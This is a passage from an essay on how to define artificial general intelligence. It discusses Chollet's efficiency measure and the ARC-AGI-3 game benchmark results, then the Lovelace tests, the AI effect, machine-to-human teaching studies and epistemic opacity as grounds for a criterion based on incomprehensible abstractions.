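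Suppose two programs both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 10, starting with 5 units of priors. One needs 5 units of experience and scores 10/(5 + 5) = 1. The other needs 95 units and scores 10/(5 + 95) = 0.1. They play equally well, but the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure. The lookup table scores zero, however well it plays, because every situation it encounters is already stored in it.

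Chollet avoids the problem of weighting all computable environments by comparing general AI with people on tasks within human experience, and he wants both to start from similar knowledge. This makes the definition more usable, but its terms are still hard to measure. It is unclear how many units of priors a newborn has, or how much of a language model's training text counts as experience for a particular task. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that Chollet formalizes these terms with algorithmic information theory, the theory of program lengths that Legg and Hutter also used. Exact scores therefore can't be calculated here either, and applying the definition requires a simpler test.

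### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs a series of such tests. By the foundation's definition, an AGI could learn every skill that people can learn, and would learn it no less efficiently than they do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its newest test, a set of 135 small games that the foundation's studio designed. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

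The designers wanted prior knowledge to help as little as possible. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as a green light for "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries, and some things pursue goals.

The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took (a) with a human baseline (h), and squares the ratio:

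score = (h/a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels count for more. The score depends only on actions in the game, so thinking does not lower it. The number of actions is thus a proxy for Chollet's "experience".

The human figures come from 458 participants, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

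When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Scores were still below 1% in the spring, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. Half a year after the launch, one model had nearly a perfect score:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
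| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. By then, ARC Prize also listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, so the rise was not limited to OpenAI's models.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had argued for such features in July, on the grounds that commercial developers fit the setup to each model anyway. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than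 at maximum effort in the standard one. TNW also warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the setups were different. In the standard setup, the score still rose sharply, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust special setups. In an early trial, researchers who knew a few of the games built a setup by hand that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. OpenAI's adapter, however, contains no advice about the games. It lets the model keep its train of thought between moves, as the human participants could. The adapted score is therefore the fairer measure of what Astra can learn, while the standard score is better for comparing companies.

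ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had grasped how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

ARC Prize said at the launch that even a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Much of what people learn to do lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of the games.

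The score also leaves out part of Chollet's fraction, because it counts the actions a model takes in a new game but not the experience it gained in training. This was already a problem with the earlier ARC puzzles, which use numbers for colors. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the right color code in its reasoning without being told it, and concluded that the puzzles were well represented in its training data. A company could likewise train a model on thousands of games that resemble those in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation keeps most of its games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones, which limits the advantage of such training but cannot rule it out. Astra's result is strong evidence that it learns new games efficiently, but it is still unknown how efficiently it learns when its training is counted as experience.

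### Building new abstractions

Chollet's definition does not specify what happens inside a system when it learns well. In 2023, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argued that general intelligence is the capacity to build new abstractions of any kind and to plan with them. People do this when they treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. Each abstraction follows its own rules, so someone who knows how individual traders behave still has to learn how a market behaves. Ruthenis thought that any agent needs this capacity to cope with a world too large and detailed to model in full, since it cannot know in advance which abstractions it will need.

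He contrasted this with a system that fills in the blanks in a vast stock of abstractions. A language model can solve an equation whose unknown is called "vulpnftj", although it has almost certainly never seen that word as a variable. According to Ruthenis, it can do this because training has given it a general routine for equations, with a slot for the variable's name. More abstract routines, for doing mathematics or imitating an author, have larger slots. By combining routines, the model can respond sensibly to almost any request, even one that nobody has made before. But only training can add a new routine, so the model cannot add one while it works. In psychologists' terms, Ruthenis thought the models of 2023 had enormous crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to handle new problems).

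He admitted that the difference is hard to detect from outside. A model may play a newly invented game well only because the game blends others it has already learned. Inventing a new field of science would be conclusive, but he thought only a superintelligence could do that on request. So he based his judgment partly on how the models were built and trained, and partly on their record, since their ideas seemed stale to him and they had made no scientific breakthroughs.

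OpenAI has since said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The company's Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model. No one can now cite a lack of breakthroughs as evidence that language models have no fluid intelligence.

This does not show that Ruthenis was wrong about the models of 2023. Companies have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and *ARC-AGI-3* credits this change with their first measurable fluid intelligence. A proof also does not automatically meet his definition, because a mathematician can settle a famous question by cleverly combining known methods. Applying the definition would require checking whether a proof introduces a concept that earlier mathematics lacked and whether the rest of the argument was planned using that concept.

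The argument that every AI proof merely recombines stored ideas has become weak. Much of the best human mathematics also combines existing ideas, and nobody concludes that the mathematicians who produced it lack general intelligence. Most people would fail a test that required them to found a new science. The proofs of 2026 therefore make it more likely, though not certain, that current systems have the capacity Ruthenis described.

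### Dependence on people

A proposal from 2026 locates narrowness in the amount of human help a system needs to adapt. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, starts from hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before or during training because the system does not derive them from data. They include the number of layers in a network and the size of the steps in which training adjusts its weights. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such choices and sometimes several hundred. He defines four stages:

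- Narrow systems have many settings that people must choose.
- Automated systems tune those settings with another program, which has settings of its own.
- Adaptive systems have no settings for people to choose, and still perform competitively on a diverse range of tasks.
- General systems also form their own goals.

Kriuk says that no system has reached the third stage, and he does not expect models to reach it through size alone. He grants that large language models cover a huge range of tasks, but people still choose the prompts, the extra training and the documents a model can draw on, which he also counts as hyperparameters. The model also cannot change its own structure. For a problem that suits a simple decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions), a large language model uses the same billions of weights as for everything else.

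Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly fit this picture. It learned each game without anyone retuning it, but its score depended heavily on whether engineers chose the standard or the adapted setup. Under Kriuk's criterion, that choice would count as a remaining sign of narrowness.

Human choices are hard to count because an engineer can remove a setting by fixing it at a default value, which makes the program no more adaptable. Kriuk's requirement of good performance on diverse tasks guards against this, but then his definition depends largely on breadth. A system could also do well with no human choices and still follow goals that people gave it, and many people would call such a system AGI. Dependence on people is a useful indicator of narrowness, but requiring complete independence seems too strict, since a person who learns a trade also depends on teachers to choose the exercises.

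### Speed of adaptation in place of AGI

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want to replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They define this as a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

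They argue that specialized systems will usually outperform general ones because resources are limited. A program that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably predict protein structures less well than one that does nothing else. An adaptable system does not need to be good at everything at once, as long as it can quickly become good at whatever is needed.

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject human performance as the yardstick and drop the word "general". Their measure is cruder than Chollet's because it doesn't adjust for what a system already knows. A system that knows Italian will learn Spanish quickly even if it isn't very intelligent. They also don't specify which tasks count as useful, so someone still has to choose a list of tasks. And a system that can learn to beat people at everything they do would be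 general by most people's standards, even if its designers didn't use the word.

### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general" because they think human intelligence, the usual model for general intelligence, is specialized. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, such as moving around and recognizing objects. People think their intelligence is general because they cannot see what abilities they lack. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player in history but who plays far worse than programs that run easily on ordinary computers.

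Others had already argued that human intelligence is not general. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test because programs have learned to do things people can't, such as telling a person's sex and age from a picture of the retina and recovering passwords from the sound of typing. Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random order, the brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun is sure that even an infant would never learn to see as well as other people.

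Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. They argue that a brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough time or memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

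People cannot learn everything, and what a mind could do with unlimited time and memory is a poor guide to what a real mind can do. But the argument against human generality works only if "general" means "able to do everything", and few people use the word that way. When Chollet calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense", he means that it covers the wide range of tasks within human experience. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but "general" can describe something with a wide yet limited range, as it does in "general store".

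Their examples also vary in strength. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on human skill, not on the range of things people can learn. LeCun's rewired eye is a stronger example because it concerns learning. But specifying a random order for a million fibers takes roughly 18 million bits, so even Legg and Hutter's formula, which includes every computable environment, would give such a task practically no weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats the others on average across all possible problems. Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, notes that this average counts every conceivable problem equally, while the problems that arise in our universe are a special selection. A mind could be very good at those problems in general without contradicting the theorem.

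Yampolskiy accepts that his definition makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing. This is another drawback, because it leaves no word for a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a human's.

### New abstractions and incomprehensible ones

The dispute matters for the comprehension criterion because it affects whether we should expect people to understand a general system's ideas. If generality means human breadth, a general system could use only concepts that people can follow. But if it means reaching well beyond the human range, as Yampolskiy believes, the system will probably find patterns where people see only noise.

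Forming a new abstraction is a different condition from forming one that people cannot understand. The shorthand that Astra invented while playing ARC-AGI-3 is a small example of the first. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to colored mechanisms. ARC Prize could read and explain these notes. Conversely, a chess program could group positions in a way that no player can follow and still be useless at any other game.

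Ruthenis's definition requires only the first condition. He thought that people can in principle comprehend anything, so in his view a machine could be fully general without having any ideas that people could never understand.

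## Inability to explain a machine as a sign of its intelligence

Ruthenis looked for general intelligence in how a machine builds and uses its abstractions. An older line of thought concerns the observer's understanding of the machine. People are more likely to call a machine intelligent when they cannot explain what it does, and several writers have asked whether that inability is evidence of the machine's intelligence.

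### Turing's "emotional concept"

Alan Turing discussed this idea in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In the last section he called intelligence an "emotional concept", meaning that whether we judge something's behavior to be intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, considers this passage the key to the Turing test, which he published two years later.

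Turing wrote that people feel little temptation to see intelligence in an object if they can explain and predict its behavior, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. Suppose a chess program always takes the most valuable piece it can. A beginner who keeps losing pieces may suspect that the program is cunning, while a player who has spotted the rule will bait it with a rook and see only a mechanical habit.

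Turing had tried a version of this himself. Computers were scarce, so he used a "paper machine", a person (B) who follows written rules for playing chess. C, a rather poor player in another room, plays against either the paper machine or another poor player, A. Turing reported that C may find it quite difficult to tell which. B could hardly mistake the paper machine for A, because B works through the rules by hand.

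Turing did not think that everything puzzling looks intelligent. The static on an old television is unpredictable, but nobody credits it with a mind, because it shows no sign of a plan. He also applied the idea to people, saying in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a January 1952 BBC radio discussion, that anyone who could see cause and effect at work in a brain would regard what they saw as "unimaginative donkey-work". Proudfoot (2014) quotes this remark in *Turing's Three Senses of “Emotional”* and concludes that, for Turing, intelligence depends partly on observers' reactions, as some philosophers say color and beauty do.

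On a more cautious reading, Turing was describing what tempts people to call something "intelligent", and they may be wrong to do so. The beginner's puzzlement in the chess example comes from inexperience, so we can learn almost nothing about the program from it.

### The Lovelace Test

The person who built a machine might be a better judge of it than a beginner, who may be too easily impressed. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci based a test on this idea in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing had replied that computers often take people by surprise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Bringsjord and colleagues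 found this reply superficial, since a program can surprise its makers merely because they were careless or not clever enough to predict what it would do.

Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, a paper about characters in computer games, gives the full conditions. An artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes the test if and only if:

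1. A outputs o.
2. A's output of o is the result of processes that A can repeat, and not of a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H nor anyone else with the same knowledge and resources can use A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions to explain where o came from.

The output o can be a story, a mathematical proof, a stretch of conversation or anything else the testers care about. The second condition excludes outputs produced by luck. In the third, the knowledge base is the set of facts and rules the program works from, and the core functions are the basic operations it performs on them. H may freeze the program, inspect every part of it and take months, or even a year or two, to find an explanation. A scientist who watched the designers at every step can stand in for H, so a machine cannot pass just because its designer has forgotten how it works.

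Bringsjord gives two examples of failure. He first imagines that OTTER, a program that searches for logical proofs, settles a question that has defeated mathematicians for decades, and that newspapers call it brilliant. OTTER still fails, because its designer can explain the proof completely from the axioms that someone typed in, the search method and the rules of inference. The second example is BRUTUS, a story-writing program that Bringsjord and Ferrucci built themselves. It could produce the sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns" only because Ferrucci had written a grammar for bizarre comparisons and marked "bleeding" as a suitably bizarre word, so the credit for the image belongs to Ferrucci.

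Bringsjord and colleagues preferred their test to Turing's because they thought Turing's encouraged trickery. A programmer can fool a judge for a few minutes with evasive replies written in advance, and the contest is then between the programmer and the judge. This trick cannot work on the programmer, who knows where the replies came from.

Bringsjord would regard a system that passed the Lovelace Test as genuinely creative, at least provisionally. But the test does not measure breadth of ability. A program that wrote inexplicably good stories and could do nothing else would pass, so even a flawless version of the test would not separate AGI from narrow AI.

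### How much explanation is enough

Whether a machine passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Bringsjord and colleagues never specify how detailed the explanation must be. If H must account for every detail, any long and complex program passes, since nobody can say why it printed 3.16 and not 3.17. If a rough sketch is enough, such as "it took the input, processed it and produced an answer", no program passes, and neither would a person, since the same sketch fits people.

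Neural networks make this problem worse. Bringsjord says that designers can explain an output if they can imagine producing it by following the program's rules. By that standard every network fails, because a patient designer could in principle do all the multiplications by hand. But doing so would not explain why the network produced one word rather than another. If the designer has to explain that, many networks pass. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues that generative models come closer to passing than older programs because their output does not come from an expert, though it also requires a system to recognize itself as the originator.

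Demanding a detailed explanation also rewards obscurity. If two programs write the same stories, one with tidy code and the other with a million overlapping rules, only the second passes, because only its designer can't explain the stories. The definition also doesn't require the output to be good. The story in Bringsjord's introductory example is brilliant, but the formal conditions require only that A output o. A program that reliably printed inexplicable gibberish would meet them, though Turing's remark about an underlying plan would have excluded it.

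Mind Matters (2020) asked Bringsjord what would convince him that a machine had passed. He said a novel of the right sort would get his attention, once he had checked that nobody had stored any of it in the machine beforehand. This standard is more practical because it requires a good result and excludes one specific explanation, copying.

Mark Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports a different criticism, that no machine could ever pass the original test because anyone with the resources to build a machine could, with enough time, also explain its output. On this view, even a system that learns would fail, because its designer can work out what data it needed. But Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, had already given a good reason to doubt this. He wrote that a computer follows its instructions exactly, but that its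 programmer doesn't necessarily know everything that will result, any more than a mathematician knows all the consequences of a set of axioms. Likewise, a network's designers can know its training data without knowing what it learned from that data.

Riedl's replacement drops the designer's explanation. A human evaluator asks the agent for an artifact of a certain type, such as a story, and sets constraints in ordinary language. In Riedl's example, the story must be about a boy who falls in love with a girl and is abducted by aliens, and the girl must save the world with the help of a talking cat. The agent passes if the evaluator accepts the result as a story that meets the constraints, even if it isn't a good one. A referee rejects any request that would be unrealistic for an average person.

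To compare agents, each evaluator i gives a series of tests with one constraint, then two, then three, until the agent fails at test nᵢ. The agent's score is the average over the set H of evaluators:

score = Σ nᵢ / |H|

If an agent fails at test 3 with one evaluator, test 5 with another and test 10 with a third, its score is 6. (Riedl describes this as the mean number of tests passed, but that mean is 5, since the agent passed 2, 4 and 9.) There is no score at which an agent counts as intelligent. Surprise still has a role, because a skeptical evaluator will set constraints that the agent seems unlikely to meet. But the evaluator judges only the artifact, so an agent can do just as well if everyone understands how it works.

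### The AI effect

Minsky had a simpler account of why understanding a program makes it seem less intelligent. He thought the word "intelligence" was mostly a label for performances that "we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared it to depth in mathematics, where a theorem seems trivial once people really understand the proof.

Other people in AI noticed the same habit, which became known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in *Machines Who Think* (2004) that once a machine solves a problem, people no longer take the solution as evidence of intelligence. Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as just computation once they understand it. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who is usually quoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

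For McCorduck and Tesler, a machine's success at a task is enough to make people think less of the task, while for Minsky and Brooks people must also understand how the machine did it. Neural networks help distinguish these two claims because they succeed at many tasks in ways that nobody fully understands. For example, after GPT-6 Astra solved the ARC-AGI-3 games, Toby Walsh replied that they test only one part of intelligence, and he did not need to know how it had solved them to say so. So people can decide that a machine is not generally intelligent without understanding how it works.

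The AI effect is also less irrational than its critics suggest. Before Deep Blue, people could reasonably guess that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat Kasparov. Anyone who learned how Deep Blue searched through chess positions could see that the method would not help it do anything else. Understanding the machine gave people good evidence that it was narrow. Without that understanding, they would have lacked the evidence, but Deep Blue would have been just as narrow.

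If the boundary between narrow AI and AGI depends on human understanding, the AI effect predicts that it will keep moving. Suppose a system counts as AGI as long as people do not understand its abstractions. Once interpretability researchers worked them out, the system would become narrow AI, even though its abilities had not changed. The same criterion would apply to people. Minsky expected the feeling of mystery about the human mind to fade too once we understood its structure, but that understanding surely would not make people any less intelligent.

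Replacing "do not understand" with "cannot understand" avoids this result. If researchers later explained the system, they would show that it had never met the criterion. But then nobody could be sure that a system met the criterion while someone might still explain it.

### Michie's grades and the machine as teacher

The British AI pioneer Donald Michie took the opposite view of unexplained machines. In 1988 he proposed three grades of machine learning:

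- Weak: the system's performance improves as it gets more data.
- Strong: the system also states what it has learned in a form that people can read.
- Ultrastrong: the system also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would if they had studied the data alone.

*Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo and most of modern machine learning in Michie's weak grade (his "weak" and "strong" are unrelated to Searle's). If AlphaGo's designers could not explain one of its moves, the Lovelace Test would count this in its favor, but Michie would consider it a shortcoming. Michie graded systems by how useful their knowledge is to people, so his grades do not show whether a system is narrow or general.

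Stephen Muggleton and colleagues designed experiments to test for the ultrastrong grade. They use inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for a short set of logical rules that fits the examples it is given. From a family tree and some pairs of grandparents and grandchildren, for instance, it might learn that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. If the data list only mothers and fathers, the program can invent "parent" as an intermediate concept, an abstraction that a person can read.

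To measure the benefit of an explanation, the researchers compare two groups of people on new examples:

E = τ(explained) − τ(alone)

Here τ(explained) is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation, and τ(alone) is the average score of people who studied only the examples. A machine can qualify as ultrastrong only if E is above zero and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

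*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Muggleton and various co-workers met this standard in three areas. In the first study, people read the learned rules directly and used them to recognize relationships. Later studies put the rules into words and pictures, and taught people a winning strategy for a game and a method of sorting lists. The explanations hurt people's performance when following them took more effort than solving the problem unaided. But when the explanations worked, people could use ideas they had been less able to find on their own. Failing to discover a machine's idea is therefore weak evidence that a person could not understand it.

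In those studies, experts had written the templates for turning rules into explanations. Ai and colleagues, who include Muggleton, tested whether language models could do this work. Their task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. Participants had to choose the first test to run, and the best one divides the possible faults as evenly as possible. If p is the smaller share, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

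H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A test that splits eight possible faults into two groups of four yields 1 bit of information, and one that splits them into groups of one and seven yields about 0.54 bits. Participants' scores depended on how much information their tests yielded, and choosing the best available test earned a score of 1.

A logic program called Hopper learned the strategy from a few circuits. Two language models that specialize in code described Hopper's rules in plain English, and a third model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three models then graded the results, and the researchers chose the final texts from the top quarter after checking them for errors. The grading models rated explanations of this kind above the experts' templates from the earlier studies.

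Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took very long over the questions. Of the remaining 144, 40 learned by practicing with feedback, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 also read short explanations by experts. Everyone was then given five problems with circuits, five with a clog in a system of water pipes, and five that required finding a number in an ordered list. Halving the possibilities works in all three settings.

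The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations beat the self-taught on circuits by about one standard deviation, while the models' explanations gave no detectable advantage. This subgroup result is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis done after the planned comparison had shown no effect. The language models were also much weaker than today's, so newer ones may teach better.

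The strategy is simply to choose the test that comes closest to halving the number of possible faults. Ai and colleagues suspect that the models' explanations were too wordy for such a simple rule. If we took people's failure to learn from a machine as proof that its ideas were beyond them, we would mistake bad teaching for superhuman thought.

### A statement of the comprehension criterion

Several recent works consider AI whose ideas people cannot follow. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that AI systems may make discoveries with new mathematics that they can share with one another but not explain to people. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns of theories that predict experiments very accurately but that no human can understand. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) asks whether people will increasingly be able to verify a machine's discoveries before they understand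 them. These works treat such ideas as something capable AI might produce, and none uses them to define AGI.

Minsky's remark about performances that we respect but do not understand comes closer. But he was explaining how people use the word "intelligence", and he went on to warn against denying that computers can think just because we cannot find intelligence in any one part of a program. None of these writers, from Turing onward, asserts the comprehension criterion outright. A reasonably exact version, which combines their ideas, is:

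A system S is AGI if and only if there is an abstraction a such that

1. S formed a itself,
2. S uses a, so that altering a inside S would change what S does, and
3. nobody in group G can understand a under conditions C.

The first condition excludes concepts that designers built in, and it may be hard to satisfy fully. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) still considers it an unsolved problem how a machine can transform its own language of description and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. A network that learns to represent check in chess without being taught to does something like this on a small scale. The second condition excludes patterns that are present in a network but do not affect its output.

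The third condition leaves three things open: who belongs to G, what they have to do to show that they understand, and how much time and help C allows them. Earlier writers chose very differently:

| Source | Who tries to understand | What they must understand | Time and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1948 report | any observer | the rules of the machine's behavior | not specified |
| Bringsjord and colleagues | the designer, or someone equally well informed | how the machine produced one output | up to about two years, with full access to the program |
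| Ai and colleagues | members of the public | a strategy, well enough to use it on new problems | a short lesson with an explanation |

The words "if and only if" also combine two claims that a person could accept separately. The "if" part makes a single incomprehensible abstraction enough for AGI, even in a system that only plays chess. The "only if" part means a machine that could do every job on Earth would still not be AGI if someone in G could understand each of its abstractions.

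## What it could mean for an abstraction to be beyond human comprehension

The comprehension criterion requires an abstraction that nobody in some group can understand, which is ambiguous in two ways. First, people could fail to understand what a machine produced, how it produced it, or an idea it used along the way. Second, they could fail only until someone studies the machine properly, or for as long as human brains stay as they are. The same system can be AGI under one reading and narrow AI under another.

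### Outputs, mechanisms and concepts

Most people who use a pocket calculator understand its output, because they know what it means for 17 × 23 to equal 391. They also have the concept of multiplication. But few could explain the mechanism the chip uses to compute the answer.

In some computer proofs, only the output is beyond human comprehension. Pythagorean triples are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether one can color every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one color. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The concepts are simple, and programmers understand well how the computer searched through the cases. But the proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and a person reading 25 characters a second would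 need about 250,000 years to finish it.

One of Yampolskiy's examples is a program that predicts a person's sex from a picture of the retina. Anyone can understand its output. But eye doctors had not known that the retina reveals a person's sex, so they lacked a concept for what the program had detected in the picture and could not say what it was.

The comprehension criterion concerns abstractions, such as the concept the doctors lacked. People who call AI incomprehensible often mean that its mechanism is hard to understand, but that difficulty may depend on how engineers happened to build it. Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that networks are hard to understand because they consist of huge numbers of similar, densely connected units with no clear parts. Erden expects that learning systems built from nested modules would be about as comprehensible as complex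 software, which specialists can decipher, though it may take several of them. If that is right, two systems with the same abilities could differ greatly in how well people understand their mechanisms.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers were discussing incomprehensible mechanisms before large language models existed. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave two definitions that later writers often use:

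- A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if there is some relevant element of it that X does not then know.
- It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if knowing every relevant element is "impossible, given the nature of X".

The relevant elements are roughly the ones that matter for justifying the result. They can differ between people, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to mention.

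San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity can disappear as a person learns more, while essential opacity depends only on what the person is capable of knowing. San Pedro also argues that opacity comes in degrees. Someone can make an essentially opaque process less opaque by learning part of it, but only down to a certain minimum.

Humphreys considers most computer simulations essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to language models, because neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind an answer in real time.

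Humphreys' reason for writing "impossible, given the nature of X" is practical, although the phrase sounds like an absolute limit. A person could do any single step of a simulation, but there are too many steps to do them all. Humphreys insists that philosophers of science should pay attention to what people can do in practice as well as in principle. His "essential" opacity therefore comes from limits on human speed, memory and lifespan.

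An opaque process can still have a result that is easy to understand. Suppose a computer adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one at a time. At one addition per second, a person would need more than 31,000 years to check the work. But the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in one line, and a schoolchild can learn why it works. Humphreys similarly argues that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by simulation, the opacity would disappear.

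*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep their programs secret, most people cannot read code, and even specialists with full access struggle to understand a program that combines thousands of features at once, because people do not reason that way. Disclosure could end the secrecy and training could teach people to read code, so only the mismatch with human reasoning matters for the comprehension criterion.

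Burrell illustrates this mismatch with a network that recognizes handwritten digits and with a spam filter. Toner cites nearly the same systems, zip code readers and spam filters, as typical examples of narrow AI. If an opaque mechanism were enough to make a system AGI, some of the most familiar narrow systems would qualify.

### Three strengths of "cannot"

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a modern physicist who arrives in AD 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work. People then lacked the background to understand a transistor, but their brains were like ours, and with enough schooling their children could have learned the physics. An abstraction of this kind is within human comprehension even though people have not yet understood it.

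The 200-terabyte proof is different because no amount of schooling would let anyone read it all. Each line is easy, but the whole proof is too long to read in a human lifetime.

An abstraction would be in principle beyond human comprehension if people could not grasp it even with unlimited time, unlimited paper and a perfect teacher. Nobody has an undisputed example of such an abstraction, and philosophers disagree about whether one could exist.

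The choice of definition affects whether the retina program's concept counts as incomprehensible. If "cannot understand" means "has not yet understood", the concept was incomprehensible when the program first worked, and would stop being so once a doctor identified the pattern it used. If it means "could not understand in a lifetime", the answer depends on how complicated the pattern is.

### Cognitive closure

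The best-known argument that some things are beyond human comprehension in principle comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and people grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as the property of being an electron. Electrons are real even though monkeys can't think about them. McGinn sees no reason why this series should end with humans. Human minds are products of biology, as human bodies are, so he expects them to be good at some tasks and bad or useless at others.

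McGinn also describes an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It could still notice that some things need explaining, but it would always be puzzled by them. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but we cannot form the concept of that property.

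McGinn's definition of cognitive closure is close to what the strongest form of the comprehension criterion requires, whether or not he is right about consciousness. An AI's abstraction would be incomprehensible in principle if human minds were cognitively closed to it.

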